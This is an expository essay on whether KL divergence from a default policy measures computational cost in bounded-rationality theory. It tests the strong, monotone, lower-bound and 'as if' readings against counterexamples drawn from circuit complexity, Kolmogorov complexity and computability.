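# KL divergence and the computational cost of a policy

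## What does it mean to say that KL divergence is the cost of a decision?

Classical decision theory describes an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. It ignores the time, memory and energy that real agents need to work out which action that is. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope fleeing a predator, which would catch it before it could consider every escape route. Bounded rationality is the study of agents with limited time, memory or energy for making decisions.

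One group of models in this field uses information theory to define the cost of a decision. The agent starts with a default policy, a distribution over actions that it has before deliberating and that carries no cost. It ends with a distribution better suited to the task, and the cost depends on how far this distribution is from the default, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The literature calls this a resource cost, a deliberation cost or a computational cost. The last name invites comparison with the running time, memory use and program length that computer scientists measure. The formula for KL divergence contains none of these quantities. It compares two probability distributions, and whether it rises and falls with the amount of computation is a separate question.

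### The objective and the policy that maximises it

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state of the world, the probability of each action. With only one state, a policy is a single distribution p over the actions. Write q for the default policy. The KL divergence of p from q is

KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log [ p(a) / q(a) ],

the average, under the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the default's. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and with logarithms to base 2 its unit is the bit. If the policy ever takes an action to which the default gives probability zero, the divergence is infinite, which *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) lists among the measure's limitations.

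The agent then chooses p to maximise

Σₐ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) KL(p‖q),

which is expected utility minus the KL divergence divided by β. The number β is the inverse temperature, a name from physics, where an expression of the same shape is the free energy. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe it as the exchange rate between units of information and units of utility. They also state the assumption that carries most of the weight: many different factors may constrain an agent's deliberation, and the theory condenses all of them into this one number.

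The best policy has a closed form:

p*(a) = q(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, with Z = Σ_b q(b) exp(βU(b)).

This is the Boltzmann policy. It multiplies the default probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, then divides by Z, the partition function, so that the probabilities sum to one. It is optimal because the objective can be rewritten as (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p*), where only the second term depends on p, and that term vanishes exactly when p equals p*. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β goes to infinity it puts all its probability on the best action. The sum in Z runs over every action, and *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors* (2015) notes that a very large set of actions can make this sum infeasible to compute.

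A small case shows the sizes involved. Let there be four actions with utilities 1, 0, 0 and 0, let the default be uniform, and let β be ln 3. The factor exp(βU) is then 3 for the first action and 1 for each of the others, so the Boltzmann policy is 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6. Its divergence from the default is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ (2/3), or 0.21 bits. Always taking the best action costs log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Other inverse temperatures give other points on the same curve:

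| Inverse temperature | Probability of the best action (also the expected utility) | KL from the default, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ln 3 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| ln 9 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Each further quarter of a unit of utility requires more bits than the one before: 0.21, then 0.58, then 1.21. At β = ln 3, each bit subtracts 0.63 units of utility (ln 2 divided by ln 3, because the formula for the Boltzmann policy uses natural logarithms). Net utility is therefore 0.25 for the default policy, 0.37 for taking the best action half the time, and −0.26 for always taking it. An agent at this temperature does better if it doesn't always take the best action, and this is the model's explanation of why bounded agents make mistakes.

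### Many states and one default

Most agents face a changing world. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (Gottwald and Braun, 2018) models this with a state s that occurs with some probability. The agent turns one fixed default q into a policy p(·|s) for that state, and the limit applies to the KL divergence averaged over states. This average depends heavily on the default, so the next question is which default makes it smallest.

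Let m be the agent's average policy, that is, how often it takes each action when one ignores the state. The logarithm of p/q is the logarithm of p/m plus the logarithm of m/q, and averaging both sides over states and actions gives

average KL from q = average KL from m + KL(m‖q).

Only the last term contains q, and it is zero when q equals m. The best fixed default for a given set of behaviours is therefore their average. What remains is the mutual information between states and actions, which is the number of bits an observer learns about the state from seeing the action. Psychologists usually call this quantity *policy complexity*, and *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* introduces it as the average number of bits needed to encode a policy with arbitrarily small error. If the agent can choose the policy and the default together, each depends on the other and there is no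 longer a closed-form solution, so one computes them alternately until they converge.

Suppose the four-action problem comes in four equally likely states, each with a different best action. The average policy is uniform, so the average KL divergence from it is still 0.21 bits for the Boltzmann policy and 2 bits for perfect choice. Now suppose the first action is best in every state and the agent always takes it. Its average policy is then the same as its policy, so the mutual information between state and action is zero, whereas the KL divergence from a uniform default is 2 bits. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, simulate a milder version with twenty states, some more likely than others. An agent whose default is its own average policy reaches the same expected utility with fewer bits than an agent with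 a uniform default. The KL divergence therefore measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from the default policy the modeller gave it.

### What a computer scientist would count

Computer science has several measures of computational cost, and they give different results even for very simple policies. For example, an agent might read thirty switches and take one action if an even number are on and another if an odd number are on.

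Running time is the number of elementary steps a given program takes to produce an action. A sensible program for this policy looks at each switch once, so it takes a few dozen steps. Storage is the number of bits the agent needs to store the policy. A table with one entry for every setting of the switches takes 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, while the program takes a few lines. Working memory is the space the program needs while it runs, not counting its own text. Here that is one bit for whether the count so far is even or odd, plus a record of its place in the row of switches. Description length is the length of the shortest program that implements the policy, however slowly that program runs. Circuit size is the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes the action from the state. Here, 29 gates that each compare two bits are enough.

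Storage and running time are properties of a particular implementation. The table and the program produce identical actions, but their sizes differ by a factor of millions. Description length is a property of the policy itself once we fix a programming language, and so is circuit size once we fix the kinds of gate. KL divergence depends on the policy and the default, and in that respect it is more like description length and circuit size than storage and running time.

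In the theory's own papers, the cost can stand for many different resources. Ortega and Braun list time, money, food, computational effort, knowledge and opportunity costs. Gottwald and Braun (2019) add the comparisons in a search algorithm, the samples in a Monte Carlo algorithm (one that estimates by random draws) and the number of data points available to an inference. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) note that a cost of this kind depends only on the initial and final distributions and ignores the process between them. They accept it as a stand-in for a single resource that varies, such as processing time. When time, memory and power all matter, they can't be weighed against each other in one number without assumptions about the process.

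Ortega and Braun, who founded the approach, end *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) by leaving to future work how their resource costs relate to "space and time requirements when computing optimal actions". Their 2012 paper repeats the remark almost word for word. The 2011 paper starts from axioms about utility, and the 2012 paper from axioms about the cost of changing a state of information. Both add an analogy with thermodynamics, but neither derives the KL cost from a count of computational steps.

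### Finding a policy and executing it

Each of these measures can apply to finding a policy or to executing it. An agent finds a policy by evaluating options, simulating outcomes or searching until it settles on what to do. It executes the policy when it encounters a state and produces an action. Executing a policy can take much less computation than finding it, just as a sailor can read in seconds a tide table that took lengthy arithmetic to compile.

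The founding papers are about the process of finding an action. Ortega and colleagues model deliberation as a search that turns the default policy into the final one, and they contrast it with a perfectly rational procedure that evaluates all N candidates one by one and keeps the best. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* also describes deliberation as a search, in which the decision-maker queries the utilities of actions before selecting one.

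Work on policy complexity tends to treat the cost as that of storing and executing a policy. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* takes mutual information as the cognitive cost and appeals to Shannon's theorem on noisy channels, which concerns the minimum number of bits needed to convey a signal. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, use policy complexity to limit which policies an organism can implement, and they use the KL divergence in each state to predict how long it takes to act there. Their simulated agents practise for a thousand episodes in small grid worlds before evaluation. The formula for reaction time has no term for that practice, so it accounts only for the choice an agent makes once it has learned.

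In the four-action example, an agent that does not know the utilities may have to inspect all four actions before it finds the best one, while an agent that already knows the utilities just takes the first action. With a uniform default, the KL divergence is 2 bits for both. A defender of the theory can fairly reply that the experienced agent should have a different default, one that already favours the first action, which reduces its KL divergence to zero. But that default then has to record everything the agent has worked out before, and the KL divergence does not include the computation needed to work it out.

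### Four forms of the claim

People who call KL divergence the cost of computation can mean four different things, and evidence against one of them may leave another standing.

The strongest claim is that KL divergence is proportional to computational cost. Wu and Sims model reaction time in a state as a baseline plus a constant times the KL divergence in that state. They set the baseline to 0.001 and the constant to 1 and call both settings arbitrary, so their simulations show what proportionality would imply but do not test it. Ortega and Braun also write that changes in states of knowledge have costs proportional to the information. They allow a different conversion factor for each physical device, since setting a molecule to one of two positions takes less work per bit than turning a train round. Once the factor is fixed, proportionality predicts that always taking the best action in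 the four-action example needs nearly ten times as much computation as taking it half the time.

A weaker claim is that computation always increases with KL, though not necessarily in proportion. Gottwald and Braun rely on this claim in 2018 to justify KL as a stand-in for every resource. They write that "any resource must be monotone in processed information", and they take KL as the measure of processed information. Very different algorithms can satisfy the claim. Narrowing 1,024 equally likely options down to one corresponds to a KL of 10 bits. A search that repeatedly halves a sorted list needs about ten comparisons to do this, and a search that checks entries one by one may need about a thousand, but both counts grow with the length of the list. The claim would be false if one policy had a larger KL than another but took less computation.

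The word "must" in that sentence has little support. The 2018 paper doesn't derive the claim, and the 2019 paper makes monotonicity part of the definition of a cost function. The definition is also weaker than the slogan. It ranks one distribution above another only if shifting probability from less likely to more likely actions can turn the second into the first (adjusted for the default, and apart from relabelling when the default is uniform), so many pairs have no ranking. Gottwald and Braun give the pair (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). Against a uniform default, KL puts the first higher, at 0.085 bits to 0.063. The sum of the inverse squares of the probabilities, which belongs to a family of measures that their definition admits, puts the second higher, at 37.5 to 36. They do prove that, for a fixed utility function and default, every admissible cost rises along the Boltzmann policies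 as the inverse temperature rises. That result covers the rows of the table above but not two arbitrary policies, and it applies to running time only if running time is an admissible cost.

The third claim is that KL is a lower bound on the computation needed to reach a policy. Gottwald and Braun argue for it by splitting decisions into steps. Suppose that making a decision in one go never costs less than the sum of the costs of its parts, and that a choice between two equal options costs one unit. Then choosing one option out of four costs at least two units, one out of eight at least three, and one out of N at least log₂ N, which is the KL divergence. They say only that one "might" draw this conclusion from the way KL adds up over steps, and they leave open under which conditions a cost splits into a multiple of KL plus a remainder that is never negative. If KL is a lower bound, the cost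 of a policy close to the default can still be arbitrarily high. The bound fails if a policy far from the default takes too few steps to reach, and how few is too few depends on how many steps count as one bit. Unless that rate is fixed, the bound rules nothing out, because one can always choose a rate low enough to satisfy it.

The last claim is that agents behave as if KL divergence were a cost. It arose from a problem with subtracting computational costs from utility. Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that subtracts from each policy's utility the time or space a Turing machine would need to evaluate it. This gives the agent a new optimisation problem with its own computational costs, which must also be subtracted, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, they propose an agent that does not know its limits. It tries to maximise utility, runs out of resources unexpectedly, and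 commits to whatever it has found. To an outside observer, its choices look like a deliberate trade-off between utility and cost. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the largest number. The agent follows a fixed rule, but its result varies between runs, and drawing more balls shifts the distribution of results towards the maximum.

Gottwald and Braun (2020) concede that the regress arises for a KL cost, as it does for time and memory costs, if the agent has to solve the trade-off itself, since the new problem may be harder than the original one. They also suggest avoiding it with the "as if" reading, in which the free-energy objective describes a distribution of choices without specifying the mechanism that produces them. Choice frequencies can confirm or refute that description, but they cannot show how many steps the agent took,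 because two agents with the same frequencies may differ in running time by any factor.

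## Can a policy far from the default be cheap to compute?

If KL divergence from the default is proportional to the computation a policy requires, rises with it, or sets a lower bound on it, then a policy far from the default must take a lot of computation. This is easiest to check for policies that ignore the state and always take the same action.

### Constant rules

Let an action be a string of n bits, and let the default be uniform over all 2ⁿ strings. The rule "always output zeros" gives probability 1 to a string that has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the default, so its KL divergence from the default is n bits. A program for this rule is a loop that writes n zeros. Its length doesn't depend on n, except for the roughly log₂ n bits needed to write down n.

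The loop takes n steps and the KL is n bits, but an agent that follows the default also has to write n bits. Because the default counts as no work in the theory, the KL should be compared with the extra work a policy takes over the default, which here is zero. An agent could draw a random string first and then overwrite it with zeros, but it doesn't need to.

The constant rule even takes less work than the default, because it needs no coin tosses and the default needs n. *Efficient Rejection Sampling in the Entropy-Optimal Range* (Draper and Saad, 2025) restates a result of Knuth and Yao: drawing from a distribution with as few fair coin tosses as possible takes between H and H + 2 tosses on average, where H is the distribution's entropy. With a uniform default, KL is exactly n − H, so each extra bit of KL lowers the minimum number of tosses by about one. Gottwald and Braun (2018) wrote that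 minimising complexity means minimising "the number of bits required to generate the actions", presumably meaning bits of information about the state. With a uniform default, reducing KL generally increases the number of random bits needed.

With a uniform default, KL is also the same for every constant rule. It is 1,000 bits for both "always output zeros" and "always output this patternless string of 1,000 bits", although the zeros need only a short program and the patternless string needs one of about 1,000 bits, since the program has to contain the string. Most strings are patternless, because there are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, enough for fewer than one string in a thousand. KL is therefore close to the description length for nearly all constant rules, but it is far too high an estimate for the simple ones, which an agent is most likely to use.

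### Actions the default excludes

KL can be large even when an agent has only two actions, if its default strongly favors one of them. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and its default goes right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The policy "always go right" then has a KL of 1,000 bits but takes one step to compute. Lowering the default probability further increases the KL without limit, while the policy stays the same. If the default never goes right, the KL is infinite, even for a policy that goes right once in a million decisions.

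Gottwald and Braun avoid an infinite KL by requiring the policy to give zero probability to every action that has zero probability under the default. That is reasonable if a zero means that the agent can't take the action, but often it means only that the agent doesn't usually take it. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* uses data from a game in which each player gives between 0 and 40 tokens to a common pool. One of its defaults puts all the probability on giving nothing, which earns each player the most. Anyone who ever gives a token then has an infinite KL, though giving one token is no harder to compute than giving none. To keep the KL finite, the paper assigns a low probability to the excluded actions, and the result depends on the probability chosen. Always giving one token has a KL of about 10 bits if its default probability is one in a thousand,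 and about 20 bits if it is one in a million.

### Repeated decisions

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences of decisions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) similarly defines the cost of a plan as the sum of the KL from the default at every state in the plan.

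An agent on a grid has four possible moves and a uniform default policy. If it always moves up, each move adds 2 bits to the KL divergence from the default, so a million moves add 2 million bits. The program is a loop with a 20-bit counter, or without the counter if it runs forever. Its running time grows with the number of moves, but so does the default's. The KL divergence therefore grows without limit while the description length and the extra work per move stay almost the same.

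A default learned from the agent's own behaviour solves the problem for this rule. Wu and Sims use a running average of past actions, which would soon put nearly all its probability on moving up, and the KL would fall to almost zero. The same default does not help with an agent that alternates between up and right, with its last move as part of the state. The running average stays near one half for each move, so the KL stays at about 1 bit per move for as long as the agent continues, even though its program is a short loop.

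### Matching a known target

In the next example, the agent responds to a state that keeps changing, and it can trade utility against KL. The state is a target string of n bits that the agent can read, with all targets equally likely. The action is also a string of n bits, and its utility is the number of positions where it matches the target. This utility function is called OneMax, and Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, describes it as the best-studied test problem in the theory of randomised search.

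Let the default be uniform again. Since U counts matches, the Boltzmann policy's factor exp(βU) is a product with one term per position: e^β for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The partition function is a sum over 2ⁿ strings, but it collapses to

Z = ((1 + e^β)/2)ⁿ,

and the policy treats each bit separately, matching it with probability r = e^β/(1 + e^β). To execute the policy, a program goes through the positions once. At each one it reads the target bit, copies it with probability r and flips it otherwise. That takes about n steps at any temperature. The KL divergence is n(1 − h(r)) bits, where h(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the entropy of one match-or-mismatch. For n = 50:

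| Inverse temperature | Chance of matching each bit | Expected matches | KL in bits | Positions processed | Lower bound on average coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 25 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| ln 3 | 0.75 | 37.5 | 9.4 | 50 | 40.6 |
| ln 9 | 0.90 | 45 | 26.6 | 50 | 23.4 |
| ln 99 | 0.99 | 49.5 | 46.0 | 50 | 4.0 |
| infinite | 1.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A learned default makes no difference here. The targets are equally likely, so the agent's average policy is uniform at every temperature.

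An agent can also reach the policy in the last row by blind search, drawing strings from the default until one matches the target in every position. This takes 2⁵⁰ draws on average, or about 10¹⁵, which is 13 days at a billion draws a second. The agent that compares 50 bits ends up with the same policy and the same KL.

An agent that is given the target arguably has nothing left to deliberate about, so suppose instead that the target is hidden and the agent can only try strings and learn their utility. It can start from any string, flip one bit at a time and keep each flip that raises the utility, which takes at most 51 trials. Better methods exist for long strings, and Doerr reports that about 2n/log₂ n trials are enough. If utility were 1 for a perfect match and 0 otherwise, no method would beat trying strings in random order, which takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ trials on average for n = 50. If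 each position were worth a different power of two, two trials would be enough for any n, because the first result reveals which bits match. For n = 50, always choosing the best action has a KL of 50 bits in all three problems, but the length of the search varies with how much each trial reveals.

These cases show that a policy's computational cost is not proportional to its KL divergence from the default. In the table, KL rises from 0 to 50 bits while the number of positions processed stays at 50. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) quantifies computational resources as KL divergence and models limited resources as an upper bound on it. With a bound of 25 bits, an agent can match at most about 44.5 of the 50 bits on average, even though matching all 50 takes no more steps.

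Computation also doesn't always increase with KL. "Always output zeros" has a KL of 50 bits and never reads the target, whereas the policy at inverse temperature ln 3 has a KL of 9.4 bits and has to read at least part of it. This is true even if coin tosses don't count as work. If they do count, the work falls as the inverse temperature rises. Gottwald and Braun's theorem that every admissible cost rises along the Boltzmann policies therefore does not cover this program's running time.

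The agent that always goes right is a counterexample to the lower bound. Its KL from the default can be arbitrarily large, yet it takes only one step, so no lower bound of a fixed number of steps per bit holds in general. When the default is uniform over n-bit strings, such a bound does hold for total running time, but only because writing out the action takes n steps.

None of this contradicts the claim that agents behave as if KL divergence were penalized, since that claim implies nothing about the number of steps. But it leaves the mistakes in the target problem unexplained. An agent would not save any steps by copying the target badly.

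### Defaults that favour simple rules

A defender of KL as a measure of computation can answer, as with the experienced agent in the four-action example, that the default should be different. Sensible agents expect repetition and simple patterns, so their default should give simple rules a high probability, which would make the KL of those rules small.

The most general default of this kind is Solomonoff's universal prior, which gives a rule with description length K a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. The KL of a deterministic choice is minus the logarithm of its weight, so it is at most about K bits. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives a bound of this sort, under which a choice that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a KL of at most 1,016 bits. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also covers infinite sequences, showing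 that if a program can produce a deterministic sequence, the total KL over all its steps is at most the length of the shortest such program. Moving up forever, or alternating between up and right, therefore has a total KL of at most a small fixed number of bits.

The target example is harder to remove by changing the default. If the default is one fixed distribution q over actions, the average of −log₂ q(target) over 2⁵⁰ equally likely targets is at least 50 for any q, so a policy that always matches the target has an average KL of at least 50 bits. The KL can be small only if the default also depends on the target and already tends to copy it. But such a default already does the computation we wanted to measure.

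The universal prior has the same problem in a more extreme form, since an agent given this prior has something no program can compute. Approximating it helps only on average. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose divergence from the universal one is at most a small number η. Its extra error, averaged over rules by prior weight, is of order η, but for infinitely many individual rules it can be of order η·2ᴷ. This is because a rule can always produce an opening that is very rare under the universal prior, and a predictor can do badly after that opening with hardly any effect on its overall divergence.

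For any computable default, some simple rule is far from it. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, shows how to construct one. At every step, the rule runs the default on the history so far and takes whichever of two actions the default makes less likely. The default never gives that action a probability much above one half, so the rule's KL divergence from the default grows by about 1 bit or more with each decision. The rule's program is the default's program plus a few lines. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) contains a related result, that no single computable predictor keeps its KL bounded over all horizons.

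Legg also shows that a predictor that eventually predicts every sequence with a description length of up to k bits must itself have a description length of roughly k bits. Legg's example of such a predictor runs all programs of up to k bits in parallel, which for k = 100 means about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. The argument also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, provided that reversing a one-bit prediction takes little computation. A default must therefore be a more complex program to be close to more of the simple rules, and KL does not include that complexity.

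Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) built practical versions of such defaults in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*. In one agent, the penalty for an action depends on how many bits it adds to a compressed record of recent actions. The compression program, LZ4, replaces a repeated stretch with a reference to an earlier copy, so constant and periodic behaviour incurs little penalty. On eight simulated movement tasks, the agent learned at least as fast as a similar agent with a uniform default, and faster on most of them. But LZ4 only finds repeats, so it would hardly shorten the binary digits of the square root of 2, even though a short program can print them. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge that the compression program takes extra computation and determines which sequences the agent favours. They suggest a further penalty on the description length of the compression program,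 or of the learned model that another of their agents uses in its place.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) develops a similar idea from the principle of minimum description length, which looks for the shortest combined description of a model and of the data given that model. Here the data are the agent's policy, and the model is a simpler default policy that the agent also learns. KL measures only how far the agent's policy deviates from the default. Both policies run on identical recurrent neural networks with the same inputs, so producing an action takes the same amount of arithmetic regardless of the KL.

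## Can a policy close to the default be expensive to compute?

When an agent chooses between two answers and its default gives them equal probability, no policy can be more than 1 bit from the default, but there is no limit to how much computation choosing an answer can take. Yes-or-no decisions are therefore the easiest examples of policies that are close to the default but take an enormous amount of computation.

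### One bit for every function

Suppose the state is a string of n bits and the default gives "yes" and "no" a probability of one half each. A deterministic policy gives probability 1 to one of the two answers in each state, so its KL divergence from the default is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit, in every state, whichever answer it gives. This is true of a policy that always answers yes, one that answers yes when the number of ones in the state is even and no when it is odd, and one that reads its answer from a table filled in by coin tosses. In Wu and Sims's formula, reaction time in a state depends only on the KL there, so all three policies would take equally long.

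With 2ⁿ states and two possible answers in each, there are 2^(2ⁿ) deterministic policies. A default learned from the agent's own behaviour distinguishes them only by how often they answer yes. The policy complexity of "always yes" drops to zero, and that of a policy that answers yes in one state out of a hundred drops to 0.08 bits. But nearly all of the policies answer yes in very close to half of the states, so the default learned from each one is almost uniform and its policy complexity stays at almost exactly 1 bit. Summing the KL from a uniform default over the states, instead of averaging it, doesn't distinguish the policies either, because the sum is 2ⁿ bits for every deterministic policy, including "always yes".

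### Counting circuits

Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that almost all of these policies need circuits of about 2ⁿ/n gates. His proof is a counting argument that depends on no unproved assumption. *On the Incompressibility of Truth With Application to Circuit Complexity* (2025) presents it as a comparison of description lengths. Writing down a circuit of s gates takes about s log s bits, while the policy's full table of answers has 2ⁿ bits.

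In a circuit of s gates that reads a state of n = 100 bits, each gate combines two bits into one. There are 16 ways to do this, so specifying which one a gate uses takes 4 bits. Each of the gate's two inputs is either a bit of the state or the output of another gate, and takes log₂(n + s) bits to specify. The total is 4 + 2 log₂(n + s) bits per gate. But the order in which we list the gates doesn't matter, so this counts each circuit s! times. Correcting for that reduces the count by about log₂ s − 1.4 bits per gate, to about log₂ s + 5.4.

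A circuit of 10²⁸ gates then takes about 98.5 bits per gate to describe, or 9.85 × 10²⁹ bits. The table of answers has 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Circuits of this size can therefore implement at most a fraction 2^(−2.8 × 10²⁹) of all policies. A typical policy would need more than 10¹⁷ chips of a hundred billion gates each to answer a single question, though its KL is 1 bit. Shannon's bound is also right to within a constant factor, because every yes-or-no function has a circuit whose size is at most a constant times 2ⁿ/n. Lupanov proved this, and *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) restates it.

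One could object that no agent has any use for a patternless table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. The counting argument doesn't identify any particular function that needs so many gates, and the proved bounds for functions with a short definition are far lower. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives the best bound as of October 2026 as about 3.1n gates for an n-bit state, with a preprint reporting 3.5n. A month later, Zhou (2026), in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors*, reproduced a newer bound by Weis that grows faster than any fixed multiple of n but is still far below 2ⁿ/n. Finding short rules that provably take a long time to compute requires turning from circuits to programs.

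### Short rules that take very long, or for ever

Suppose the state is the n-bit text of a program. The agent runs the program with that text as input for up to 2ⁿ steps. The agent answers no if the program outputs yes within that limit, and yes otherwise.

No program that always finishes within 2ⁿ steps can implement this policy, because when given its own text, it produces one answer and the policy requires the other. A program that meets this limit only on long states also fails, because adding comments can make its text as long as needed. The policy is still computable. A program for it needs a simulator and a step counter, which fit on a few pages, and it takes somewhat more than 2ⁿ steps. For a text of 100 bits, a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years. More generally, the time hierarchy theorem shows that for any reasonable limit on running time, some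 yes-or-no problem cannot be solved within the limit but can be solved with a little more time.

This policy has a short program and a KL of 1 bit in every state, so neither its description length nor its KL indicates its running time. A long enough program could quickly look up the answers for 100-bit states in a built-in table, but the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries and would be useless for longer states.

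Without the step limit, the policy still has a KL of 1 bit in every state, but no program can compute it. The agent now answers yes if the program in the state eventually stops when run on its own text, and no if it runs forever. This is a version of the halting problem. If some program H implemented the policy, one could write another program that runs H on its input, then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. Given its own text, that program would stop exactly when H's output said that it doesn't, so H can't exist.

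### Bringing KL close to zero

The agent can move almost all the way back to the default without making its task much easier. This matters because these policies have a KL of one bit, the largest possible in this setting, so a defender might say that they are not close to the default at all.

Let f be a hard function, and let the agent give the right answer, f(s), with probability ½ + ε and the wrong one otherwise. Its KL divergence from the default in each state is

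KL = (½ + ε) log₂(1 + 2ε) + (½ − ε) log₂(1 − 2ε).

For small x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2. If we put x = 2ε and collect terms, the first-order terms cancel, leaving a KL of about 2ε² nats, or 2.9ε² bits. At ε = 0.01, when the agent is right 51% of the time, the KL is 0.0003 bits. The agent's policy is then also the Boltzmann policy at an inverse temperature of 0.04, if a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so under the theory the agent would have the resources for hardly any deliberation.

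Anyone who has a program for this policy can use it to compute f. They run it N times on the same state, with fresh coin tosses each time, and take the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−2Nε²). Setting this to 0.01 gives

N = ln 100 / (2ε²) = 4.605 / 0.0002 ≈ 23,000.

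(Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative estimate, and about 13,500 runs would be enough in practice.) If the policy took T steps, we could find the right answer with 99% confidence in about 23,000T steps. So if finding f with that confidence takes at least B steps, the policy takes at least about B/23,000 steps.

Shannon's bound applies to circuits that are right in every state, so the vote needs more runs for the bound to carry over. With about 347,000 runs, the chance of a wrong majority in any one state falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The expected number of wrong states among all 2¹⁰⁰ is then below one, so at least one sequence of coin tosses gives no wrong states, and the circuit can use that fixed sequence. If f needs 10²⁸ gates, a circuit for the policy that is right 51% of the time therefore needs at least about 3 × 10²² gates. "Always yes" needs no gates, yet its KL is more than 3,000 times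 larger. The claim that computation always increases with KL fails here too, by a far wider margin than in the target problem.

For typical functions, a direct count gives a better figure. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* extends Shannon's argument to circuits that are right in only slightly more than half of the states. If the fraction is ½ + γ, the number of gates for almost every function is of order γ²2ⁿ / log(γ²2ⁿ), and a construction by Andreev, Clementi and Rolim matches this up to a constant factor and a term of order n. A circuit that tosses coins can't do better on average, since one can fix the tosses at their most favourable values. For n = 100, with γ equal to ε:

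| ε | KL per state, in bits | Runs for 99% confidence | Total KL of those runs, in bits | Order of magnitude of gates, typical function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 230 | 6.7 | 10²⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 23,000 | 6.6 | 10²⁴ |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 2.3 million | 6.6 | 10²² |
| 0.000001 | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 2.3 trillion | 6.6 | 10¹⁶ |

The table partly supports KL as a measure of computation. For a typical function, each time ε falls tenfold, the least KL and the least number of gates needed for that accuracy both fall about a hundredfold. The match fails for simple functions, as it does for constant rules. Answering whether the number of ones is even takes only 99 gates at full accuracy, but has the same 1 bit of KL as the typical function.

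Even for a typical function, the policy that takes the fewest gates to compute is different from the policy with the least KL from the default. The policy with the fewest gates is deterministic, so its KL from the default is 1 bit in every state, and it is right in 51% of the states. The policy with the least KL is right with probability 0.51 in every state.

The last row also shows that the argument has a limit. If ε shrinks as fast as 2^(−n/2), the number of runs grows like 2ⁿ, and we can no longer use the vote to infer how hard the policy is to compute. This limit doesn't apply to the halting problem. If a program always finished and was right with probability even slightly above one half, we could solve the halting problem by going through all the program's possible coin tosses and calculating which answer is more likely. So a policy can differ from the default by an arbitrarily small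 amount in every state, and still be one that no program can compute.

### Rare hard states

A policy can also have a small KL if it rarely departs from the default. Suppose the state has 120 bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the first 20 bits are all zero, the agent computes a hard function of the other 100. Otherwise it tosses a coin, as the default does. The hard case occurs in one of every 2²⁰ states, about one in a million, so the average KL is about a millionth of a bit.

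The circuit and its storage are as large as before, because they must contain everything the agent needs for the hard case, however rarely it comes up. Average running time falls by the same factor of a million as the KL, but it can still be enormous, because the hard function's running time has no upper limit. If the hard function takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the average is still at least 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 10²⁴.

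A model that treats each state separately avoids the averaging. The KL is then 1 bit in the hard states, but it would also be 1 bit if the agent simply answered yes in those states.

### Defaults that are expensive to follow

All these examples use a coin toss as the default, which takes almost no computation, but the theory assumes that every default takes none.

Suppose an action is a string of 100 bits, and the default chooses uniformly from a set containing exactly half of all such strings. There are nearly 2^(2¹⁰⁰) such sets, and each gives a different distribution, so each needs its own circuit. Shannon's count, now with coin tosses as the circuit's inputs, shows that almost all of these defaults need about 10²⁸ gates to draw a single action. An agent that follows such a default has a KL of zero. If the set includes the string of 100 zeros and the agent switches to always outputting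 that string, it needs no gates, but its KL rises to 99 bits.

The extreme case is Solomonoff's universal prior, which no program can compute. A default learned from behaviour can also take a lot of computation. One way to sample from an agent's average policy is to draw a random state and run the policy in it, but there may be no quicker way. Many real defaults are well-practised habits, which presumably take little computation to follow, but that is a further assumption about the default that the KL formula doesn't guarantee.

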